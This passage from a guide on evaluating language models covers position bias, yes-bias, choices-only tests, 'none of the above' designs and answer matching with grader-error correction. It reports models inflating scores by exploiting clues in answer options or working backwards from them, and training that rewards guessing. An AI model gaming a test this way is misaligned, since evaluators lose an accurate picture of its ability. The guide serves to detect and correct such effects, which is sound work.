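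Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the moving-answer experiment with newer models. When the models answered MMLU questions directly, the gap between the best and worst position was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. The gaps were often wider in other languages than in English, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. Based on tests of two DeepSeek models, Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before replying as nearly immune to position bias.

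Solved examples in the prompt can also bias a model's answers. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) isolated this effect using 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random answers, one of them marked as correct. The correct answers are arbitrary, so any score reliably above 25% comes from the format. When the correct answers in the examples had the same letter as the correct answer to the test question, some of the 13 models scored over 95%, and none averaged below 40%. Replacing the letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer brought several models close to 25%. On real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance between answer orders to about a third and slightly lowered accuracy.

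Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found no position bias in eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the answer options in their original order and 98.7% after a shuffle. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also scored about the same, 56.7% before and 57.5% after, but 150 of its answers went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. Ku takes this symmetry as a sign of random answering. However, a model that always chose A would also gain and lose about equally if the answer key were balanced, so symmetry alone is not enough to show this. Stronger evidence in the paper is that the model used the five letters about evenly and, when Ku asked the same questions five times with the options in the same order, gave five identical answers on only 35% of them.

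When the right answers are spread evenly across the options, a model's bias toward or against one position has little effect on its average score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, yet their scores in the original order were close to the four-position average. The bias can still change answers to individual questions, which matters when an evaluator studies particular cases or uses a model as a judge.

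Even capable models still tend to favor one position when choosing between two texts. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often chose the original in only one of the two orders. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation of its correct choice identified the relevant flaw 92% of the time, so most of these choices were not lucky guesses, and the order was hiding the model's ability to spot the flaw.

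Position bias can mask a preference in the same way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined whether models favour text written by models. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position. When it chose by content, it picked the model-written text 83% of the time. Its overall rate was only 63%, because always choosing the first text gives a rate of 50%, which pulls the overall figure down.

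On image questions, how much the answer's position affects accuracy varies by model family. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) divided each model's accuracy at its worst position by its accuracy at its best. The ratio was between 0.33 and 0.67 for LLaVA models, which always did best when the answer came first, and at least 0.85 for Qwen models.

A model that answers a medical question correctly in one format may get it wrong in another. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of each question, including the standard format, one without labels, one with Roman numerals, one with the right answer always at D and one without options. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the versions but was right on all seven for only 58.0% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 82.0% and was right on all seven for 45.6%.

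Much of that drop has little to do with letters or positions. In one version, "None of the provided options" replaces the right answer, so the model has to reject every other option. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on that version, so it could be right on all seven versions for at most 64.1% of questions. Another version asks for the three wrong options instead of the right one. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs.

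### Yes-or-no questions

A lean towards "yes" has the same effect as a lean towards B. To separate this lean from sensitivity, an evaluator again compares how often the model answers "yes" when "yes" is right (the hit rate, *H*) and when "no" is right (the false-alarm rate, *F*). With d′ = z(H) − z(F), the accuracy without a lean would be Φ(d′/2).

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, provide data for a worked example. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence. Because half the sentences were correct, the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F can be calculated from the share of "yes" answers *Y* and the accuracy *P*: H = Y + P − 0.5 and F = Y − P + 0.5. The last four columns are calculated from the first two.

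| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Accuracy without a lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | 59% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | 59% |

The model with the lowest accuracy, davinci3, was the best of the three at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even so, removing its lean toward one answer would have raised its accuracy only to about 63%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a reliable grasp of grammar, since people who know a rule apply it consistently.

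In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which the model gave the higher probability. The models chose the grammatical sentence nearly every time, except with clauses nested inside clauses, where people also scored below chance (47.1%). Hu and colleagues also disputed the answer key, since 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as wrong.

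The tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain the gap between the two methods. A d′ of 0.64 predicts that davinci3 would pick the right sentence from a pair about 67% of the time, far below the accuracy Hu and colleagues found. Either the direct question hid most of the model's knowledge, or comparing two near-copies is easier than judging one sentence. Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected to the comparison itself in a reply. They argued in its title, as listed in the references of *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), that applying different standards to people and models "overestimates AI performance".

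One of Hu and colleagues' tests largely avoids that objection because it used the exact prompt that people had seen, with one letter for "correct" and another for "not correct". The lean disappeared for every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people when scored with Dentella and colleagues' own answer key, but both davinci models stayed near chance, so the two methods still disagree for those models. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) supports Hu and colleagues' method because asking for explicit judgements adds demands that make errors hard to interpret. Probability also has limits, since a correct sentence about an odd subject may be less probable than a common mistake. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) therefore looks inside models for a signal of grammaticality that is separate from probability.

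Later studies have found no general lean towards "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reworded neutral A-or-B questions in English as yes-or-no questions, and the number of negative answers rose by between 31% and 203% across five models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leans in both directions, depending on the model. A lean can also inflate a score. In one part of the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, most of the correct answers are "yes", and newer models tend to score lower on it because they say "yes" less readily.

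An evaluator who can see the probabilities can often correct for a model's lean toward one answer. The evaluator first asks the question with its content blanked out. Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 on the blanked-out question, and 0.7 and 0.3 on a real one. Dividing the real question's probabilities by the blanked-out question's gives 0.875 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", so the corrected answer is "no".

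## Testing whether the options give the answer away

A model that picks the same option in every order, and gives its letter correctly, may still have used the list of options to find the answer. In the flour question, it can rule out 600 grams because six people are fewer than twice four. A guess among the remaining options has a one-in-three chance of being right, even though the model has not scaled the recipe. Anyone who takes the score as a sign that the model could answer an open question will credit it with an ability it lacks.

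Options also let a model work backwards. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes some algebra, but a model that sees the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 can try each one and find that 3 fits. The wording of the options may also give the answer away. For example, question writers often add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true, so a model can do well by picking the longest option.

Models may often answer by elimination. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) tested models on questions that listed only wrong options, and suggested that a model may choose the option it rates least wrong without completely rejecting the others. If so, a model that passes the permutation test has a steady preference among the options, but it may not rate its choice as correct.

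Models can work backwards from an answer even without a list of options. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for right answers that models reached through invalid shortcuts, such as guessing, trying many values or starting from an answer and checking it. The rate of such shortcuts was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. A list of options makes working backwards easier because the model has only a few values to check.

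### The choices-only test

An evaluator can find out how much the options reveal by hiding the question:

1. Delete the question, along with any passage or image, and keep the options. Shuffle them so that the right answer appears equally often in each position.
2. Tell the model that the question is missing and that it should pick the likeliest answer by any means it can. Count the cases where it declines to choose separately.
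3. Compare the score with the chance level. With 1,000 four-option questions, two standard errors above chance is about 27.7%, so a higher score is good evidence that the options contain clues.
4. Read the model's reasoning on the questions it got right, rewrite options that gave the answer away, and run the test again.

In a demanding version of this test, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions outside its training set. The last column of the table shows their results corrected for guessing.

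| Benchmark | Chance | Score without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Two of these benchmarks were made to fix older ones. The original TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, had a four-option version in which the right answer was often the odd one out. Its developers responded with a version that has one right and one wrong option, and the trained model still got 83%. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected partly because models did worse on it without the question. The trained model did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so a benchmark can pass a choices-only test with an ordinary prompt and still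 contain clues that a trained model can use.

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, but they give away more about the answer. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options, and a model can probably learn to tell these from the options that came from real exams. This can't be the only problem with machine-written questions, because the trained model got 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which every option was machine-written. YourBench, a software tool, produced the imitation by having a language model write the questions and options from a document.

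These results show that the clues exist, but a model tested in the normal way may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, well below 41%. The results also don't separate the effect of clues in the wording from the effect of knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a model might choose the right option because it has learned that the other is a myth.

### What models do when the question is missing

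Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined how models choose an answer when they see only the answer options. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (a set of school science questions). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

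Every model scored well above chance when shown only the options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where chance is 25%. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not. Giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason made its reasoning much longer but barely raised its score without the question.

The prompt had a modest effect on scores. Balepur and colleagues told the models to use "any strategy necessary", and when they used a standard prompt instead, GPT-5 Mini's choices-only score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4%. Adding "I don't know" as an option lowered it to 48.5%. They attribute such drops mainly to models declining to choose, so an evaluator who uses a prompt that makes it easier to decline may underestimate how much the options reveal.

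To see where the right answers came from, the researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC questions and sorted the strategies into five kinds:

- recalling a fact that makes one option stand out
- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- noticing what the options have in common, for example that three of them are non-renewable resources
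- guessing the missing question and then answering it
- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Some of the models' explanations relied on shallow cues, but on ARC those explanations were less likely to end in a right answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure. When a model tried to guess the missing question and chose correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%.

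This evidence depends on the models' explanations, which may not describe how the models chose their answers. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. Models mostly kept the same answer when they started to reason, and more than 90% of the time GPT-5 could tell from an explanation which option the model had picked. The researchers also altered the options of 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks make the explanations more credible, but a model could pass all three and still leave a cue that influenced its answer out of its explanation.

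Memorisation is another possible explanation. ARC and MMLU have been public for years, and a model trained on a question may recognise it from its options. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but a model can retain the gist of a question without its wording. Balepur and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

Even so, the findings weaken the common objection that a benchmark must be flawed if models can do well without the questions. A model that knows spiders don't eat grass has some of the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Subtracting the choices-only score from the full score is therefore a poor way to measure ability, because the choices-only score shows how much the options could have helped, which may be far more than they did. If a model gets 90% with the questions and 55% without them, the subtraction leaves 35%, but the model might have answered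 most of the other 55% correctly from the question alone.

The objection still holds for anyone who wants to predict how a model will do on open questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain does not supply four diagnoses, one of them correct. For this purpose, help from the options inflates the score even when the model uses them intelligently, for example by reconstructing the question.

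Some clues are easy to remove once an evaluator has found them. One ARC question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. The replacement follows a standard rule for writing questions, that all the options should be of the same kind.

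### Questions about an organ that does not exist

If a test is about something invented, nobody can have learned the answers, so a score above chance has to come from clues in the questions or options. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, built such a test around an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The models then wrote 488 four-option questions in total, in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and translated them into French.

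The models averaged 63.8% on questions about an organ that does not exist, without having seen the textbooks. Correcting for guessing turns this into 52%, which would normally suggest that they knew about half of the facts. Two physicians each got 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what random guessing would give, so whatever clues the models used were not obvious to people with medical training.

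Griot and colleagues then studied DeepSeek-V3 more closely, with and without the questions and with and without step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that the models often relied on shallow cues, test-taking strategies and made-up facts. Two models further trained for medicine, one of them only on multiple-choice questions, did better than their base model in English but not in French. Training on multiple-choice questions may have taught them how to take such tests. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* warns of the same risk in reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for guessing or simple elimination.

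The effect may be smaller on real exams. Language models wrote all the questions about the Glianorex, so the right option may have looked natural to other language models. In Chandak and colleagues' test, the options gave away much less on MMLU, which includes many questions from human exams. The long case descriptions could also have contained hints, so the options may not account for the whole 63.8%.

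### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

To learn how much a model gains from options in practice, an evaluator has to compare its score with and without them on the same questions. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They presented the questions in five ways:

- *Options only:* the model sees the options without the question, reasons and picks one.
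- *Standard multiple choice:* the model sees the question and options together, reasons and picks one.
- *Question only:* the model reasons and gives a free answer.
- *Two stages:* the model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one.
- *"None of the above":* this replaces one of the options, and sometimes that option is the right answer.

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Raman and colleagues therefore removed questions that were unfinished sentences or contained phrases such as "which of the following". This left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions.

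All models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of size) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they gave free answers. The first version of the paper gave this gap as 20 to 30 points. The 30-to-40-point range cannot apply to OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, because o3 scored 77% without options and could have gained at most 23 points.

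Some of the gap is luck. Raman and colleagues call any gain beyond lucky guesses exploitation. If *A* is the score without options:

E = (score with options) − [A + (1 − A)/k]

Suppose a model scores 50% without options and 90% with four. Guessing on the questions it missed would bring it to 62.5%, so its exploitation is 27.5 points. Nearly every model in the study scored higher with options than guessing could explain. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally gained the most, and almost all of them scored above 90% with options.

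A model may also work out a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option, such as choosing 450 grams of flour after calculating 455. This explained about 23% of the cases where reasoning models were right with options but wrong without them, and more than 80% of such cases for two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

Strict grading may have widened the gap. A program checked whether each free answer was numerically or algebraically equal to the reference, and it counted answers with incorrect extra digits as wrong. It could have marked a right answer wrong because it was in an unexpected form, whereas a multiple-choice letter is easy to grade. The gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much seeing the options helped.

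### How the two-stage format helps

In the two-stage format, a model first solves the flour question without knowing that 450 grams is an option. It then sees the list and must reply with a single letter, so it can't test the options one by one. If it has written "450 grams", it picks B, but if it has written "375 grams", it has to guess or take the nearest option.

Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for how well models do on open tasks as long as the models reasoned only before seeing the options. The model then has to work out an answer as it would for an open question, and the options only make that answer easy to grade. An evaluator can also use this format for questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, which a simple program could not grade as open questions.

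They used it to estimate how much models gain from seeing the options together with the question, beyond what the options reveal by themselves:

E = (standard score − options-only score) − (two-stage score − 1/k)

Here a question counts towards the two-stage score if the model got either the free answer or the final letter right. Subtracting the options-only score from the two-stage score gave a positive result for all but one of the models compared. This probably understates the benefit, because the subtraction also removes questions that the model could have answered from knowledge.

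Counting either answer matters because many models reached the right answer in the first stage and then picked the wrong letter in the second. Llama 3 8B did this only 0.8% of the time, but Qwen2.5-32B did it 67.5% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the final letters would have missed many of Qwen2.5-32B's right answers. It is safer to record both answers and check any disagreements by hand.

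The format works less well for reasoning models, most of which cannot answer with a single letter. They reason again once they see the options, and can then eliminate options or work backwards. In the study, they did better this way than with standard multiple choice when the researchers gave credit for either answer. Evaluators can switch off reasoning for the second stage in some models, such as Qwen3. With reasoning off at that stage, the Qwen3 models gained more from the options than any of the non-reasoning models did.

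Harder wrong options are not a reliable substitute. Without the question, reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro, relative to chance, than non-reasoning models did on the easier MMLU. For two Mistral models, MMLU-Pro's options were more revealing than MMLU's. The source of the wrong options may matter more than how hard they are. In tests such as GSM8K, which began as free-answer mathematics problems, the wrong options were real mistakes by other models. These options generally revealed less about the answer than those in tests that were multiple-choice from the start, and some models scored below chance on such converted tests because the clues pointed to wrong options.

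Wrong choices can mislead an evaluator too. According to the summary of the ICML 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made. If a model chooses 600 grams in the flour question, it may have doubled the recipe, or it may have calculated 700 grams and taken the nearest option. Its free answer from the first stage would show which it did.

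### "None of the above"

An evaluator can make elimination less useful by sometimes removing the right answer. "None of the above" has to be right often enough that the model must consider it, but not so often that picking it becomes a good strategy. Raman and colleagues therefore used it to replace the right answer in 1/*k* of the questions, and a randomly chosen wrong answer in all the others. (They worded it as "No other option is correct", since the order of the options was random.)

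In a test of 100 four-option questions, "none of the above" is an option in every question and the correct answer in 25. A model that always picks it scores 25%, the same as random guessing. A model that always picks the most plausible of the other options can score at most 75%, because those options are all wrong in 25 questions. To score higher, it has to recognise when its own answer is not among the options.

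The design reduced how well models could answer without the question. Reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than non-reasoning models on the ordinary options-only test, but only 5.3 points higher when "none of the above" was an option. The gap narrowed partly because reasoning models overused that option. They picked it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for non-reasoning models, though it was right only 25% of the time. Their reasoning suggests that they often treated the item as a trick question.

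Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on standard multiple choice when they could reason about the question first, and then again with "none of the above" among the options. When the right answer was missing, DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none of the above" in 58% of cases and a wrong option in the other 42%. It chose "none of the above" in only 6% of cases where the right answer was present, so it was not just drawn to the phrase.

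Some models handle "none of the above" badly. Qwen2.5-72B chose it on 43% of the questions where the right answer was on the list. For such a model, the design may hide real ability as well as remove the false appearance of it. A model can also get credit for a wrong calculation. If the right answer is 450 grams of flour and the model calculates 480, which is not listed, it will correctly choose "none of the above" whenever 450 is missing too. A model that always makes mistakes of this kind would score 25% on four-option questions, so the overall score still has the right baseline, but an individual right answer proves little. Evaluators should report accuracy separately for questions with and without the right answer on the list.

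### When no option is right

A question may also list only wrong answers, with no "none of the above". In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. They counted a reply as a success if the model pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum. In one condition they warned the model that the right answer might be missing, in another they gave no hint, and in a third they told it to choose regardless. The table shows some of the results and each model's accuracy when one of the two options was right.

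| Model | One option right | Warned | No hint | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 100% | 43% | 92% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base version | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 89% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

GPT-4o could add, since it was always right when the correct sum was an option, but it picked a wrong sum almost every time when neither option was right. A letter chosen under this instruction is therefore weak evidence that the model believes the answer. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku even answered sums with words such as "chair" or "apple" when the options were random nouns.

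Góral and colleagues interpret such results as a lack of "reflective judgment", the capacity to question an instruction that leads to an error. They suggest that training models to be helpful can weaken this judgment, as seems to have happened with Qwen2-Math-7B. But DeepSeekMath-7B did not follow this pattern. Without a hint, its base version succeeded 92% of the time, its instruction-trained version succeeded 12% of the time, and the version trained further on human preferences succeeded 100% of the time.

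Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results support a simpler explanation for at least some of the failures, which is that the model was following the prompt. It identified the missing answer 99% of the time when the prompt suggested that the answer might be missing, so it could do the task. Without that warning, it followed the instruction to reply with one letter, which allowed no other response. Its low score mostly reflects how it interpreted that instruction. Results from the condition that tells a model to choose regardless are even harder to interpret, because a model that obeys the prompt is scored as failing.

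The exact wording of the answer instruction also matters. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80% across six versions of it, compared with 43% with the original. Step-by-step reasoning also improved scores greatly. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

People make the same mistake. Góral and colleagues gave 50 participants 27 ordinary questions and three with no right answer. On average, participants got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right but noticed only two of the three that had no right answer, and 14 people noticed none. To test whether a model or a person can tell that the right answer is missing, an evaluator has to give them a way to report it, such as a "none of the above" option or permission to reply in words.

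## Asking for free answers and grading them

An evaluator can leave out the answer options so that they don't reveal the answer. A person or program then has to decide whether the model's free answer is right, which is harder than comparing the letter it chose with the correct one.

### Questions that work without options

The flour question works without answer options, but many questions need them. To work without options, a question has to make clear what kind of answer is expected and have only one right answer, apart from differences in wording.

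Options can also show how to read a question. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the "total change in entropy" when nitrogen gas slowly doubles its volume. The reference answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is the change for the gas alone. That value is not among the ten options, which hints that the question means something else. (Gemma missed the hint. When it saw the options, it calculated 2.88 and picked the nearest, 3.2.)

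Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate whether each MMLU-Pro question could be answered without its multiple-choice options. About 5,500 of 12,000 passed. Two of the researchers then examined 800 of these, spread across subjects, and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had a single right answer. They also kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The filtering removed many more MMLU-Pro questions from law, psychology and history than from subjects with numerical answers.

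This selection can change a score by itself. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of calculation and law questions, and a model can answer 85% of the calculation questions and 60% of the law questions. It scores 72.5%. If all the calculation questions are kept but only a quarter of the law questions are, it scores 80% on the remaining questions, even if removing the options doesn't change its accuracy in either subject. An evaluator should therefore compare the two formats on only the questions that were kept, and report how the mix of subjects changed.

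### Answer matching

In answer matching, a second language model compares the free answer with a reference answer:

1. Give the model the question without the options. Let it reason as it likes, but tell it to put its final answer between two markers.
2. Give the second model, the matcher, the question, the final answer and the reference answer, which is usually the text of the correct option.
3. Tell the matcher to check only whether the answer matches the reference, and not to judge for itself whether the answer is correct.
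4. Have it return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of 1s.
5. Have people grade a sample of the same answers, to measure how often the matcher is wrong.

The prompt that Chandak and colleagues used requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference, so the answer "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers have to agree to within 1%. In the flour question, "0.45 kilograms" would match 450 grams, and 455 grams would narrowly fail.

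A model can also grade without a reference answer, but then it has to find the right answer itself. With a reference, it only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For some tasks, though, checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can easily check for a loop, but comparing the drawing with one reference network would reject most correct answers.

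### How well matching agrees with careful grading

Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance. If *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p* and *q* are the shares that each marks as correct, then

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a grader marks every answer as correct, the grader is right about 70% of the answers, but π is −0.18.

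They began with hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because a program can check the answers by fixed rules. The table shows how closely other ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the program's grades.

| Way of scoring | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option separately | 0.43 |
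| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, with no list in the prompt | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the low π shows that the two methods often gave the model credit for different questions.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the two researchers used web searches and calculators to grade about 800 free answers per benchmark from four models. The larger matchers agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 matchers did nearly as well. Judges without a reference agreed with the researchers less, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

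This is strong evidence that a matcher can replace a person who compares answers with a reference. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the researchers graded against the same references and had removed questions with several right answers. The low figures for multiple choice compare the option a model chose with its free answer, so they mostly reflect the model doing better when given options, not mistakes in grading the chosen letters.

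Asking for free answers lowered scores by more than 20 points on the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, where the best model got about 60%. Among the 17 models, several from OpenAI moved up the rankings, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably on the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, but not when only the suitable ones were used. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings.

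Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher. Most of the cost comes from generating the replies, and the models wrote longer replies when given options. They often solved the problem first, got an answer that was not on the list, and then tried again or went through the options one by one.

### Finding the answer in the reply

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably programs extract the answer from a written reply. Four people read 1,000 replies to multiple-choice questions from eight small models and recorded which letter each reply gave, or that it gave no valid answer. The researchers compared these records with the answers extracted by a search for fixed patterns, such as "the answer is C", and by xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure similar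 to Scott's π, multiplied by 100.

| Who or what extracts the answer | No set format | Step-by-step reasoning | Set format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| xFinder, 8-billion-parameter version | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| A second person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

Both programs did worst when the models reasoned step by step. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, the pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of step-by-step replies, compared with 0.6% of replies in a set format. These misses hid the benefit of reasoning. Scored with the pattern search, the models averaged 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% with a set format. Scored with xFinder, they averaged 60.3% and 58.0%.

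But xFinder also makes errors that raise scores. In one reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then gave the letter for Africa. The human readers marked such contradictory replies invalid, while xFinder usually recorded a letter. When Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one answer and whose conclusion gave another, the larger xFinder identified only 1.9% as invalid.

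The answer extractor xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. The researchers wrote ambiguous replies that did not settle on any option. For one kind of ambiguous reply to MMLU-Redux questions, the larger xFinder still recorded a letter 59% of the time, and 68% of those letters were correct. An evaluator using it could credit a model with correct answers that the extractor supplied.

Simple rules are sometimes the better choice. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) found that pattern matching did better than small trained classifiers on three sets of questionnaire replies. Neither result shows which method will work on a new test. An evaluator can find out by reading a few hundred replies, including every reply in which the program found no answer. Counting those replies as wrong without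 reading them would understate what the model can do.

### Vague answers and unexpected right ones

A model can also gain credit by hedging. The matching prompt described above allows a response to give extra answers as long as it includes the reference answer, so a matcher might accept "400 or 450 grams". Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, which would reveal a model that does well only under answer matching. An evaluator can also ask for a single answer and tell the matcher to reject responses that offer alternatives.

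The opposite error is rejecting a right answer because it differs from the reference. If the question is which painkiller would be suitable and the reference is ibuprofen, a matcher will reject naproxen even if it would work equally well. The matcher has applied the reference correctly, so comparing its grades with those of people who use the same reference will not reveal the problem. The question needs a list of acceptable answers, and someone who knows the subject should read a sample of the rejected answers.

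### Correcting for the grader's errors

Let *u* be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and *v* the share of right answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

p = θ(1 − v) + (1 − θ)u

This has the same form as s = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, with the grader as the only source of masking and false credit. Solving for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p − u) / (1 − u − v)

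Suppose a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 54%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The grader overstates the weak model's accuracy, understates the strong model's, and shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 30. The correction recovers the weak model's true accuracy: (0.54 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 40%.

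Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. To estimate *u* and *v*, people have to grade some answers that the automatic grader has also graded. If they find *m*₀ wrong answers and *m*₁ right ones, and the automatic grader scores *n* answers in the main test, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

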